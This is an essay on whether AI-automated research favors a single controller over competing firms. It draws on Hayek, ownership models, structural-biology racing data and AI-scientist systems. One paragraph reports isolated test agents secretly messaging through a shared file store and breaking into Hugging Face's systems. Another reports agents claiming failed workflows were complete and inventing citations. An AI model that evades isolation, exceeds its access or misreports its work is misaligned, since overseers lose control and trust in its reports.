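# Whether automated AI research makes centralized innovation viable

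## What do competing firms do for innovation that one controller would have to do?

In centralized innovation, one controller, such as a state or a firm, directs the search for new products, methods and knowledge in a field or a whole economy. It decides which research goes ahead, and it owns the results. Market economies mostly work differently. Many firms, universities, investors and public agencies each fund the research they think promising, often without knowing what the others are doing, and they compete for customers, patents or scientific credit.

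Economists have long defended leaving innovation to competing firms because nobody can know in advance which ideas will work. Automated research, in which AI systems do most of the proposing, testing and interpreting, has reopened the question, because an organization that could run a very large number of research projects in its own data centers and laboratories might no longer need rivals to find out what works. Whether it would still need them depends on what rivals contribute. Competition serves several separate functions, some of them at great expense.

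### Hayek's two arguments

The standard case against a single controller comes from two arguments that the economist Friedrich Hayek made more than twenty years apart. Readers often treat them as one argument.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan for an entire economy or many separate people should each plan for themselves. He placed monopoly halfway between the two. He argued that the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of existing knowledge. People on the spot hold much of that knowledge, which concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle. Such facts rarely reach a central office, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on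 those differences.

Prices let people adjust to a change even though hardly any of them need to know what caused it. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Its users economize and turn to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. A planner would have to bring about all these adjustments by command.

Better sensors, records and computers could in principle weaken this argument, since the knowledge exists and the difficulty is collecting it. Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody would still have to choose the experts.

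The other argument is harder to answer with more computing power. In a 1968 German lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He said these facts include which things are goods. Before anyone offers a product for sale, nobody knows that people will pay for it, so a single controller can't collect that knowledge.

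Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay by an organization that trains technologists in philosophy, illustrates the point with the Sony Walkman. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and demand arose partly because the product existed. The example is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws from it. Morita overruled his colleagues from the top of a single large firm, and a controller could also have someone like him. The market added the possibility that people like him at other firms would try their own ideas, and it left buyers free to reject the Walkman.

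Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, describes Hayek's market liberalism as resting on both the use of dispersed knowledge and the creation of new knowledge through competition in innovation. A controller might therefore collect all the dispersed knowledge and still not know what to make next.

Hayek's 1968 lecture expressly set aside the role of competition in technological progress. He also distinguished science, which looks for general regularities that have plenty of time to prove their worth, from markets, where competitors discover temporary circumstances. His argument therefore applies more directly to new products than to the proof of a theorem. He admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things, because that would require knowing everything there was to discover. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those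 that don't. Hayek thought history strongly favored competition, but societies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate competition's effect.

He even granted that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire went into a computer at a central point. But he replied that nobody knew how to do this, and that competition should be compared only with methods that are actually available. Anyone who now argues for centralized innovation is in effect claiming that a new method has become available.

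### The jobs that rivalry does

Rivals make independent attempts at the same problem. In a 1973 essay, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek tied steady improvement to people being free to try "a great many different ways of doing things", with continuous selection of the most successful. The attempts have to be independent in substance, because ten laboratories that follow the same forecast are making close to one attempt. A controller who wanted the same variety would have to keep funding approaches it considers less promising.

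An inventor in a competitive system can also take a rejected idea to another funder. If each of twenty funders has a one-in-ten chance of backing an odd but good idea, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With a single funder it is 10 percent. Funders who read the same journals and follow the same fashions do not judge independently, so the true gap is smaller. Bad ideas also get more chances when there are many funders, so such a system will fund a lot of them.

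A single controller needs a way to stop failing projects. A company with a failing project loses customers and investors, so the project ends even if its backers don't admit the mistake. A controller has to close its own projects, even when its employees object and it wants to justify the money already spent. Economists use the term "soft budget constraint" for a funder's inability to commit to stopping projects that turn out badly.

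Competition also rewards success. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) concluded from a survey of the literature that invention responds strongly to the prospect of profit, though inventors are often very uncertain about what they will get. A controller can pay salaries and prizes, and an AI system presumably needs neither. But rewards also guide what gets produced, and automated research would still need that guidance. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek argued that prices matter chiefly as a guide to what people should produce, and only secondarily as a motive for effort. Profit moves money toward whoever was right last time, and a controller would need some other rule for doing this.

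Customers who spend their own money, and could spend it elsewhere, also reveal things they would not put in a survey. Cosmos Institute retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story about a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that quiets her teething child, then sees that it is only a clear container with marbles in it. She had both at home and could have made one for less than a dollar. Kirzner's point is that she had every relevant fact but lacked the alertness to act on them. A controller with a full inventory of every kitchen might miss the toy in the same way. But the story is about a person, and it leaves open whether a machine that generates and tests combinations would miss it too.

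Last, newcomers displace incumbents. A newcomer can sell the product that an established firm would rather hold back, perhaps because a monopolist has less to gain from a new product that eats into its existing profits (the replacement effect). Hayek thought the pressure on everyone else to imitate improvements was a major reason people dislike competition. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, counted very few revolutionary innovations from socialist economies, where newcomers could not apply that pressure. A single controller would face no newcomers, so it would have to choose to make its own products obsolete.

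### What rivalry costs

Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure and called its cost "considerable". Rivals repeat one another's work, including failures, because few people publish what didn't work. They keep secrets, which prevents collaborations that might have helped both sides. They also crowd into promising areas, because each new entrant considers its own chance of winning but not how much it reduces the others' chances.

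Rivals also spend too little on findings that others can copy. Richard Nelson made this argument for basic research in 1959, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) generalized it. Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse. Suppose a finding would cost $10 million and be worth $3 million to each of eight firms, or $24 million in total. If the firm that pays for the research cannot keep the other seven from using the result, it spends $10 million to earn $3 million, so the research does not happen. A patent lets the discoverer charge for use, but the charge keeps some users away from something that would cost almost nothing to share.

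One controller over all eight firms would collect the whole $24 million and fund the work. Nelson saw a milder form of this effect in companies with many product lines, which have more places to use an unexpected result and so more reason to pay for basic research. This is the best economic argument for centralization, but it is weaker than it seems because common funding is enough to solve the problem. A government can pay for basic research out of taxes and still let hundreds of universities decide what to study.

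### A race that one controller could call off

Structural biology provides an unusually clean measurement of the harm racing does. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing a protein crystal, passing X-rays through it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether the fear of coming second makes them do this badly.

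They began with a model of two teams that cannot see each other's progress. Each team chooses how long to work, *m*, so as to maximize

*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂]

Here *P* is the protein's scientific potential, *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but ever more slowly, and *r* is the rate at which the team discounts later credit. The term in brackets is the share of credit the team expects, where *π* is its chance of finishing first, *θ*₁ is the winner's share and *θ*₂ is the runner-up's smaller share. Taking more time improves quality but lowers the chance of winning. Since *P* multiplies everything, a team with no rivals would spend as long on an important protein as on a minor one. Importance shortens the work only by drawing in competitors, which leads to the perverse prediction that scientists will do their worst work on the most important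 proteins.

Hill and Stein tested the prediction on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, keeping only the first structure of each protein. They estimated potential by predicting citations from characteristics a scientist could see before starting. Their quality score combined three technical measures of how detailed the data are and how well the model fits. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a late-stage race than those at the 10th, on a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

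The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Structural-genomics groups provided a better check. These publicly funded consortia aimed to cover the range of protein shapes and had little interest in being first to publish. They published papers on 19 percent of their structures, against 83 percent for other laboratories, and spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins. The quality of their structures still fell as potential rose, but less steeply than at other laboratories. The difference in slopes gives an estimated effect of competition on quality of about 0.4 standard deviations.

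Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who read that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that nobody else was. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. More than 8,000 researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. At $120,000 for each repeat, Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since the archive opened in 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The top of their range counts every repeated structure, whether or not it improved on the original. Counting only improvements gives $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion, which is the more believable part of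 the range, though some of those improvements might have come anyway as methods advanced. Researchers also had to wait an average of 3.1 years for the first improvement.

One controller could probably save much of this money in this field. In Hill and Stein's model, the uncertainty lies at the start, when nobody knows which team will get the protein to crystallize. Having several teams at that stage raises the odds that one succeeds, but once a team has its crystal, a second team adds nothing. A controller could therefore run several attempts at the crystal and stop all but one once an attempt succeeds.

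Early structural biologists customarily left a protein alone after a colleague announced crystals of it, until the field grew too crowded for the norm to hold. Scientists now rush partly because they overestimate the penalty for being beaten to publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losers of such races received 21 percent fewer citations, while scientists guessed 59 percent, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine. Some journals now promise to treat beaten papers like any others, which could reduce the pressure to rush without requiring a single controller.

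The setting also made planning easier, because biologists had a map of unsolved proteins, broad agreement on which ones mattered, and an objective score for the finished work. Hill and Stein use the structural-genomics groups as a rough stand-in for a benevolent planner, but these groups were several consortia working alongside ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein decline to say how much competition science should have, because competition may also draw out effort and talent that their data do not capture.

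### Who might control, and what "viable" means

The state is the traditional candidate for a single controller. It can fund research through taxes and give the results away, which removes the problem Nelson and Arrow described. Cosmos Institute recounts that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, who balked at the price. Glushkov wanted to allocate resources better, so even a working network would have answered only Hayek's 1945 argument about allocation.

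A leading AI company is a newer candidate for controller. It might keep its best research systems for its own use and move from software into medicines, materials and machines. A conglomerate could also own the AI systems and laboratories and do research for paying clients, who would bring problems from their own trades. This would preserve some local knowledge, since the clients know what they need. But a conglomerate that accepted any paying client and let them keep the results would be a supplier, and would become a controller only if it chose which problems to take and owned what it found. Control could cover one industry or a whole economy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) considers this range of scales in arguing that AI may favor central control.

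Whether any of these would be viable depends on the standard used. The least demanding standard is whether one controller can reach a goal named in advance by directing resources at it until the discovery is made. It is easy to tell when such a goal has been reached. The structural-genomics groups came close to this kind of work, although after 15 years they had still not solved the structure of every known protein.

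A harder test is whether one controller can match competing firms across many fields at once, including in developing goods that nobody has thought of yet. We can't list the goods a controller would fail to develop, so we have to compare what different systems produced over long periods and ask which of the things competing firms do for innovation the controller has some way to do.

The remaining test is whether a controller can keep getting good results after its rivals have gone. While they are still in business, it can read their papers, copy their products, hire the people they trained and use their prices to work out what its own projects are worth. Its good results in that period are partly due to the rivals, so they are weak evidence of how well it would do after the last competitor has closed.

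## Why might automated research favor a single controller?

Hayek challenged supporters of central direction to name a method that was available. Some economists now think AI provides one, because it can record knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and process far more of it than human central managers could. Either ability would weaken the case for leaving research to many separate firms.

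Brynjolfsson and Hitzig develop this argument most fully, in a model of ownership. Who owns an asset matters because people put less effort into using it well if they expect someone else to take most of the gain.

### Who should own the café?

Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each café has assets, such as its premises and ovens. A manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, like learning what the neighborhood wants to eat, and headquarters can also invest. They then divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on what it could have produced without the others. A party that could produce nothing alone therefore expects a smaller share and invests less.

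Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of hers alone, so a λ of 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could still realize with her own café and no headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add to the group across every order in which the parties could join. The two managers can work together only through headquarters, so in the half of the orderings where a manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone. In one sixth of the orderings she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last.

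Let *v* be the value of a little more effort when she works with headquarters and her own café's asset. If she owns the café, the first two possibilities give her *αv*/2 + *v*/6. If headquarters owns both cafés, she could produce nothing alone, but her effort alongside headquarters benefits from coordination and gives her *λv*/6. What she gets from completing the group is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

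*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the assets, so above this threshold everyone invests more and central ownership is sure to produce more (Proposition 1). If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to make a manager's effort at least 60 percent more valuable.

The second proposition covers knowledge that managers cannot transfer. Each café is then worthless without its manager, so when headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café adds nothing. Central ownership does not change headquarters' incentives, but it takes away the manager's fallback. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination. This restates Hayek's 1945 argument in terms of contracts.

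AI changes the result by making the manager's knowledge transferable. Software already digitizes old records and finds patterns that no person could list. It also learns from recordings of experts at work, which captures some of their tacit knowledge, meaning what they know but cannot fully put into words. Once the manager's knowledge can be transferred with the ovens, the first proposition applies again.

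An early example is the Mrs. Fields Cookies chain, whose headquarters ran its shops through a computer system in the 1980s. Headquarters used the system to tell managers when to mix dough, call in extra staff and even hand out free samples, and the managers' job was to carry out the plan.

### How much can headquarters take in?

Moving the knowledge is no use if nobody at the center can digest it. The third proposition therefore allows for *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their assets. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to win when

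*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

| Managers | Assets headquarters can process | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With 100 managers and a headquarters that can handle only 20 assets, central control is better only if coordination makes effort six times as valuable. If headquarters can handle all 100 assets, a gain of about 20 percent is enough. Processing capacity matters far more in this example than local autonomy, and AI increases that capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reasons to expect further growth in capacity include longer inputs, faster processing and better retrieval from large stores of data.

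Central ownership must win above these thresholds, but it may still win below them, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. The 6.0 threshold is high partly because of the harsh assumption that an asset headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing to what a manager and headquarters produce together. If such an asset kept its ordinary value, the threshold would fall to about 2.0.

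However, the model applies the same λ to every combination of assets, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption, and they do not estimate λ for any industry. λ must vary a great deal in research. Two laboratories working on the same disease can save each other months, while a battery laboratory and a cancer laboratory may have almost nothing to exchange. The model therefore supports a single controller within one field more strongly than a single controller over all fields.

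In one respect, the argument fits automated research better than it fits cafés, because software that runs the experiments can record every setting and reading. Without having to ask, headquarters then receives much of what a laboratory manager might know but never think to report, such as that an instrument drifts after an hour's use.

Software also does not need the incentive of owning the laboratory where it works. In the model, the only advantage of local ownership is that it motivates managers, so that advantage would disappear if software did all the local work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply in part that AI agents would still meet situations nobody foresaw, and might need the right to act on their own. A headquarters could delegate that authority, but it could also take it back.

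### Workers that can be copied

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. He argues that most forecasts focus on how smart each system will be and overlook what a firm could do with many of them.

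The firm could copy its best workers. A great human engineer takes decades to train, while an AI with the same skill could run as a million copies, each with the original's judgment and tacit knowledge. The firm could also copy a successful team and set it to a thousand projects. It could distill the central system into smaller specialists, then merge what they learned back into the central system. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers and review every decision.

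For research, merging may be the most valuable of these, because copies would not have to repeat one another's failures as rival firms do. A copy that spent a week on a useless compound would pass on the result and anything it had learned about why the compound failed. Hunches about which measurements to trust would spread in the same way. A public database of failed experiments could give competing firms some of this benefit, but they would have to write up their failures and would have reasons to leave out the useful parts.

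Patel describes the essay as casual speculation and gives himself a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Its argument depends on the assumption that copies of an AI cooperate with almost no friction, which researchers can already examine.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model around that assumption. All three are at Google DeepMind. They separate competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as their numbers grow. In their main example, output per worker peaks when the firm has

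*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

workers, where *c* is the average coordination score. A score of 0.75, which they give to ordinary human specialists, makes six the best size. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then takes over.

The formula does not include workers' competence, so making every worker ten times better raises the output of all firms without changing the best firm size. Progress on mathematics or coding tests is therefore weak evidence that firms will become huge.

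The evidence Imas and colleagues collected suggests that AI systems have not yet crossed the threshold. In one 2025 study, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing work over, or checked it badly. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Those systems are now old, but the problem persists. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in September 2026 that cooperation among agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. He credited the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

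Copies may also cooperate on something their controller doesn't want. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of files and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would score them, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel expects no conflict between what an automated firm wants and what its workers want. This episode is a reason to doubt that sharing the same weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, is enough to prevent such conflict.

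Another limit of copying is that every copy has the same weaknesses. Imas and colleagues describe a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the reverse scores. They measure competence with the harmonic mean, which is low when either skill is low, so each person scores only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and scores 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would outscore either person, but a thousand copies of it would still score 3, below the mixed team. A real controller could buy or train several different models, though it would have to decide to pay for the variety.

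The giant firm in this model also differs from a single controller in that any newcomer who could do better is free to enter, so the firm only breaks even. Imas and colleagues show how AI could make one firm the most efficient producer while the threat of competition remains, but not what the firm would do once nobody could challenge it.

### Does cheap coordination need an owner?

Connecting 100 laboratories directly to one another takes 4,950 connections, while connecting each to a center takes only 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use this kind of arithmetic to argue for a headquarters. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, use it to argue that large firms will break up, because the center can be a technical standard that all the laboratories share.

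In this model, small specialists connect their AI agents to the standard and sell their services through it. This works as long as the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of specialists who contribute to it. The specialists lose their advantage if checking requires working out who caused which error. Control also gradually returns to the center if the owner of the standard starts charging for access.

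Klein and Wieczorek expect specialists to do best where knowledge changes quickly, since a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. They expect large firms to do better where knowledge is stable or equipment is expensive. Research often combines fast-changing knowledge with expensive equipment, so their argument doesn't clearly favor either kind of firm. They also have a commercial interest, because they founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses of this kind.

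Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes a simpler objection in his comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He argues that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a café franchise, headquarters has the know-how about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of what the local café does. If AI makes knowledge easy to transfer, the café owner could acquire that know-how and stop paying for the franchise.

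Goldfarb adds that AI may spread quickly and let one person do work that used to take a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. Large firms will also have AI, so the result is weaker evidence about whether small firms could beat them. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

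Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipated part of this. They accept that knowledge flowing outward from headquarters could make decentralization possible where it was not before, but expect the center to keep its advantage wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is about how large λ is and whether a shared standard could deliver the same gains without a common owner, neither of which anyone in this exchange has measured.

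### How would the controller know it was succeeding?

Patel stops short of predicting that one firm will take over the economy, for a reason he takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen describes companies as having two levels of feedback. At the inner level, managers plan however they like and guide their decisions by measures such as the number of daily users, which give fast feedback but can be wrong. The outer level is whether the company eventually makes a profit or goes bankrupt.

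Companies can learn little from bankruptcy because it shows only that their billions of decisions failed as a whole, not which ones were to blame. Bankruptcy is still a useful test because managers cannot redefine what counts as failure.

Branwen's example from AI research is a team of programs that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each program learned from the points it scored during a match. Points came often, so it learned quickly, but it could score many while its team lost. To correct for this, the researchers also selected for winning, the actual goal, across a population of 30 programs. This slower process replaced programs that did badly in matches with altered copies of those that did well.

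A research organization faces the same difficulty. It can count papers, patents or compounds tested, but AI systems could quickly increase all of those numbers without producing anything of value. A controller with no competitors might not notice for years, because its customers couldn't alert it to the problem by switching to a rival.

Even without rivals, a controller would still have some outside measure of its work, because part of that measure comes from nature. A verifier is any way to check whether a candidate answer is right, such as a proof checker, a measurement or a clinical trial. A monopoly's drug can fail a trial just as a start-up's can, provided the controller runs the trial honestly. If the goal is specified in advance, a good verifier can do much of what the market does in Branwen's account, but it can't show whether the goal was worth the money.

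Branwen also asks why the best companies don't take over the world by reproducing themselves. Evolution requires copying, variation and selection. Companies vary and they fail, but no company can copy itself, because its people and habits do not transfer intact. An automated firm could copy itself, and Patel expects this to make such firms improve much faster than human ones.

But selection requires competing candidates. A single firm could make its departments compete and give more computing power to those that did best. Someone at the center would then have to define "best", which is the problem that outside feedback was supposed to solve. Patel adds in a footnote that the AI systems running such a firm would have complete information about it, while its shareholders would have almost none. Under a single controller, the public would be as uninformed as those shareholders and would have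 no competing firm's results for comparison.

### Allocation and discovery

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers learn to make better use of existing assets and headquarters coordinates them, but nobody invents anything. Similarly, the Mrs. Fields system could recommend which cookies a shop should promote, but it did not have to identify what people might eat instead.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early support in American data on concentration. They also acknowledge that local decisions may work better in "periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty", when reacting quickly to local information is valuable. They present this as a qualification about the transition to advanced AI, but it matters much more for centralized innovation, because the organization would be innovating permanently.

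The concession also does not refute centralization, because quick local reactions are only one of the things innovation needs, and a controller with instruments everywhere might react quickly too. The model was built for a different problem, so we cannot use its thresholds to judge whether one controller would discover as much as many competitors.

A recent computer simulation has the same gap. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In the planned version, a planner sees demand with an average error of about 3 percent, works out how much each sector must produce to supply the others, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market version, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A third version is the market with more hedging and smoother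 prices.

The program then scores each system on 11 kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. In five test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the improved market. The planner had the lowest loss every time, including under deliberately hostile conditions.

This result does not show that planning is better, as Fernández Salguero says at length. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors, or 41 percent, have no firm, and no firm may enter them. The planner supplies every sector. The program also gives the planner each sector's input requirements, while firms do not have to buy inputs. It sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the comparison begins.

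The simulation represents innovation only as an extra penalty, called "innovation miss", that depends on how much disruption the program applies. Neither the planner nor the firms can discover a new product or a better method. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test in which both would search a changing set of technologies, make irreversible investments and learn from failure. Until someone runs such a test, we can learn little about innovation from simulations of this kind.

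The exercise does settle the older and narrower point that arithmetic is no longer an obstacle for the planner. Cosmos Institute recounts that Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who defended socialism against Hayek, wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than half a second. The program took about 0.008 seconds to balance 2,600 sectors.

### How much do the knowledge objections rule out?

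Cosmos Institute's essay, written partly in answer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, disputes their premise that AI can extract what people know. It describes a bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she could not list these cues. A bank could record such meetings and train a model on them, but someone would still have to choose what to record, and the model could learn only from what that person had thought important.

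The essay concedes that cars now drive themselves, even though Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, had used driving as an example of a skill that no amount of theory could replace. It replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets another person's intentions. This distinction is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against automating research than against automating banking, because much of a chemist's tacit knowledge concerns how materials and instruments behave. Human scientists also depend on other people's choices of what to measure, and they still make discoveries.

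The essay's other main objection draws on Kirzner's point about entrepreneurs' alertness. An entrepreneur acts on an opportunity that nobody has recognized, so no one could have inferred it from existing data. Even a failed venture creates knowledge, because it shows that a certain product does not sell at a certain price.

This objection would be decisive against a planner who only calculated, but an automated research program can also run experiments or sell products and learn from the results, as an entrepreneur does. The essay's better point, which holds however capable AI becomes, is that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system may be unable to restore it if that proves a mistake.

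Readers disputed the essay in comments on Cosmos Institute's site. One observed that predictions of the form "AI excels at X, but falters at Y" have often proved wrong over the past decade. Another pointed out that when a start-up succeeds, a large firm often had the same tools, and employees with the same idea who left because nobody would listen. AI might help large firms judge their employees' ideas better, so that fewer employees would have to leave.

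The most important reply is that the arguments about tacit knowledge and alertness explain why an economy will not become totally planned, but don't show that it can't become much more centralized than it is now. Neither a human body nor an ant colony has a central planner, since individual cells or ants do most of the work, but a body is far more centralized than a colony. Another reader thought today's central planning could expand tenfold, and worried about the damage a state might do with it.

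This reply seems right about large firms and ambitious states, which could run far more research than they do today while other organizations kept operating. But the comparison with a body doesn't support the case for a controller that had absorbed all its competitors, because bodies compete with other bodies.

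## How much of the research process can AI systems carry out?

Patel imagines a firm where AI systems as capable as people do every job. The AI scientists of 2026, meaning systems that carry a research project through several stages, are more limited. They can do much of a project alone, from planning an experiment to drafting the paper. They need people mostly to choose the problem and to decide whether to believe the answer.

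### Inside The AI Scientist

The process is easiest to follow in The AI Scientist, a program that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is given a subfield of machine learning and produces a finished paper. The program uses existing language models rather than a new one, sending them a long series of instructions and giving them tools such as a literature search and a computer to run code on.

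It starts by building an archive of research ideas. For each one, the model writes a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan for testing it. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea that is too similar to published work.

The program then runs the experiments. One version starts from human-written code and works through the plan in order. The other writes its own code and improves it by tree search, which means trying several variants, keeping the best and branching again from there. It first gets a simple version working, then tunes the settings, runs the planned experiments and finally removes parts of the method to see which matter. The model takes notes after each experiment.

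The model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It returns to the database for 20 rounds of literature search and must justify each citation it adds. An automated reviewer then writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a last step combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

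Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66 percent, which is the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers also reached 66 percent in a 2021 experiment that measured how well they agreed with one another.

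The automated reviewer and the human reviewers had equal scores, but the automated reviewer erred mostly by accepting bad papers, and the human reviewers by rejecting good ones. Judged against the conference's decisions, the automated reviewer accepted 83 percent of the good papers and 52 percent of the bad ones, while the human reviewers accepted 48 percent of the good papers and 17 percent of the bad ones. If 30 out of 100 papers were good, the automated reviewer would accept about 61 papers, including 25 good ones, and the human reviewers would accept about 26, including 14 good ones. A controller that used such an automated reviewer to decide which projects to continue would rarely cancel a good project, but it would keep funding many bad ones.

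The evidence that the papers are improving comes from the same reviewer. It gives higher scores to papers produced with newer language models, and to papers for which the tree search could try more experiments. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. So a richer organization can apparently buy better papers as well as more of them, though the scores come from a lenient reviewer.

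With the organizers' consent, the team also submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop on ideas that disappoint in deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The team withdrew all three, as it had promised.

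This was a modest success. The workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them. The experiment shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but is weak evidence of how often the system would do so on its own.

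Yamada and colleagues list the usual faults as underdeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the idea, weak methods and invented or inaccurate citations. Outside evaluations have found similar faults in comparable systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) surveyed these evaluations in September in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. In one, only 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims even in work that had passed.

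Another test gave AI agents 97 complete scientific workflows to carry out, and the best configurations finished 20. The evaluators examined 849 failed runs and found that 641 ended with a message that the work was complete. This would be a serious problem for anyone managing thousands of automated projects, because if they trusted those messages, they would count about three quarters of the failures as successes.

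### Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos

The AI Scientist works on machine learning, where every experiment is a computer program. In biology, somebody usually has to handle cells or chemicals unless a robot laboratory can do it, so the best-known AI scientists in that field divide the work with people differently.

| System | What people supplied | What the system did | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
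| Co-Scientist (Google) | A research goal and laboratory work | Several agents proposed, debated, ranked and refined biomedical hypotheses | Human collaborators, by experiment |
| Robin (FutureHouse) | A research goal and laboratory work | Searched the literature, proposed hypotheses and experiments, analyzed the data and revised the hypotheses | Human collaborators, by experiment |
| Kosmos | An objective and a prepared set of data | Investigated for 12 hours at a time, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of code, then wrote a report | Experts, who graded individual statements |

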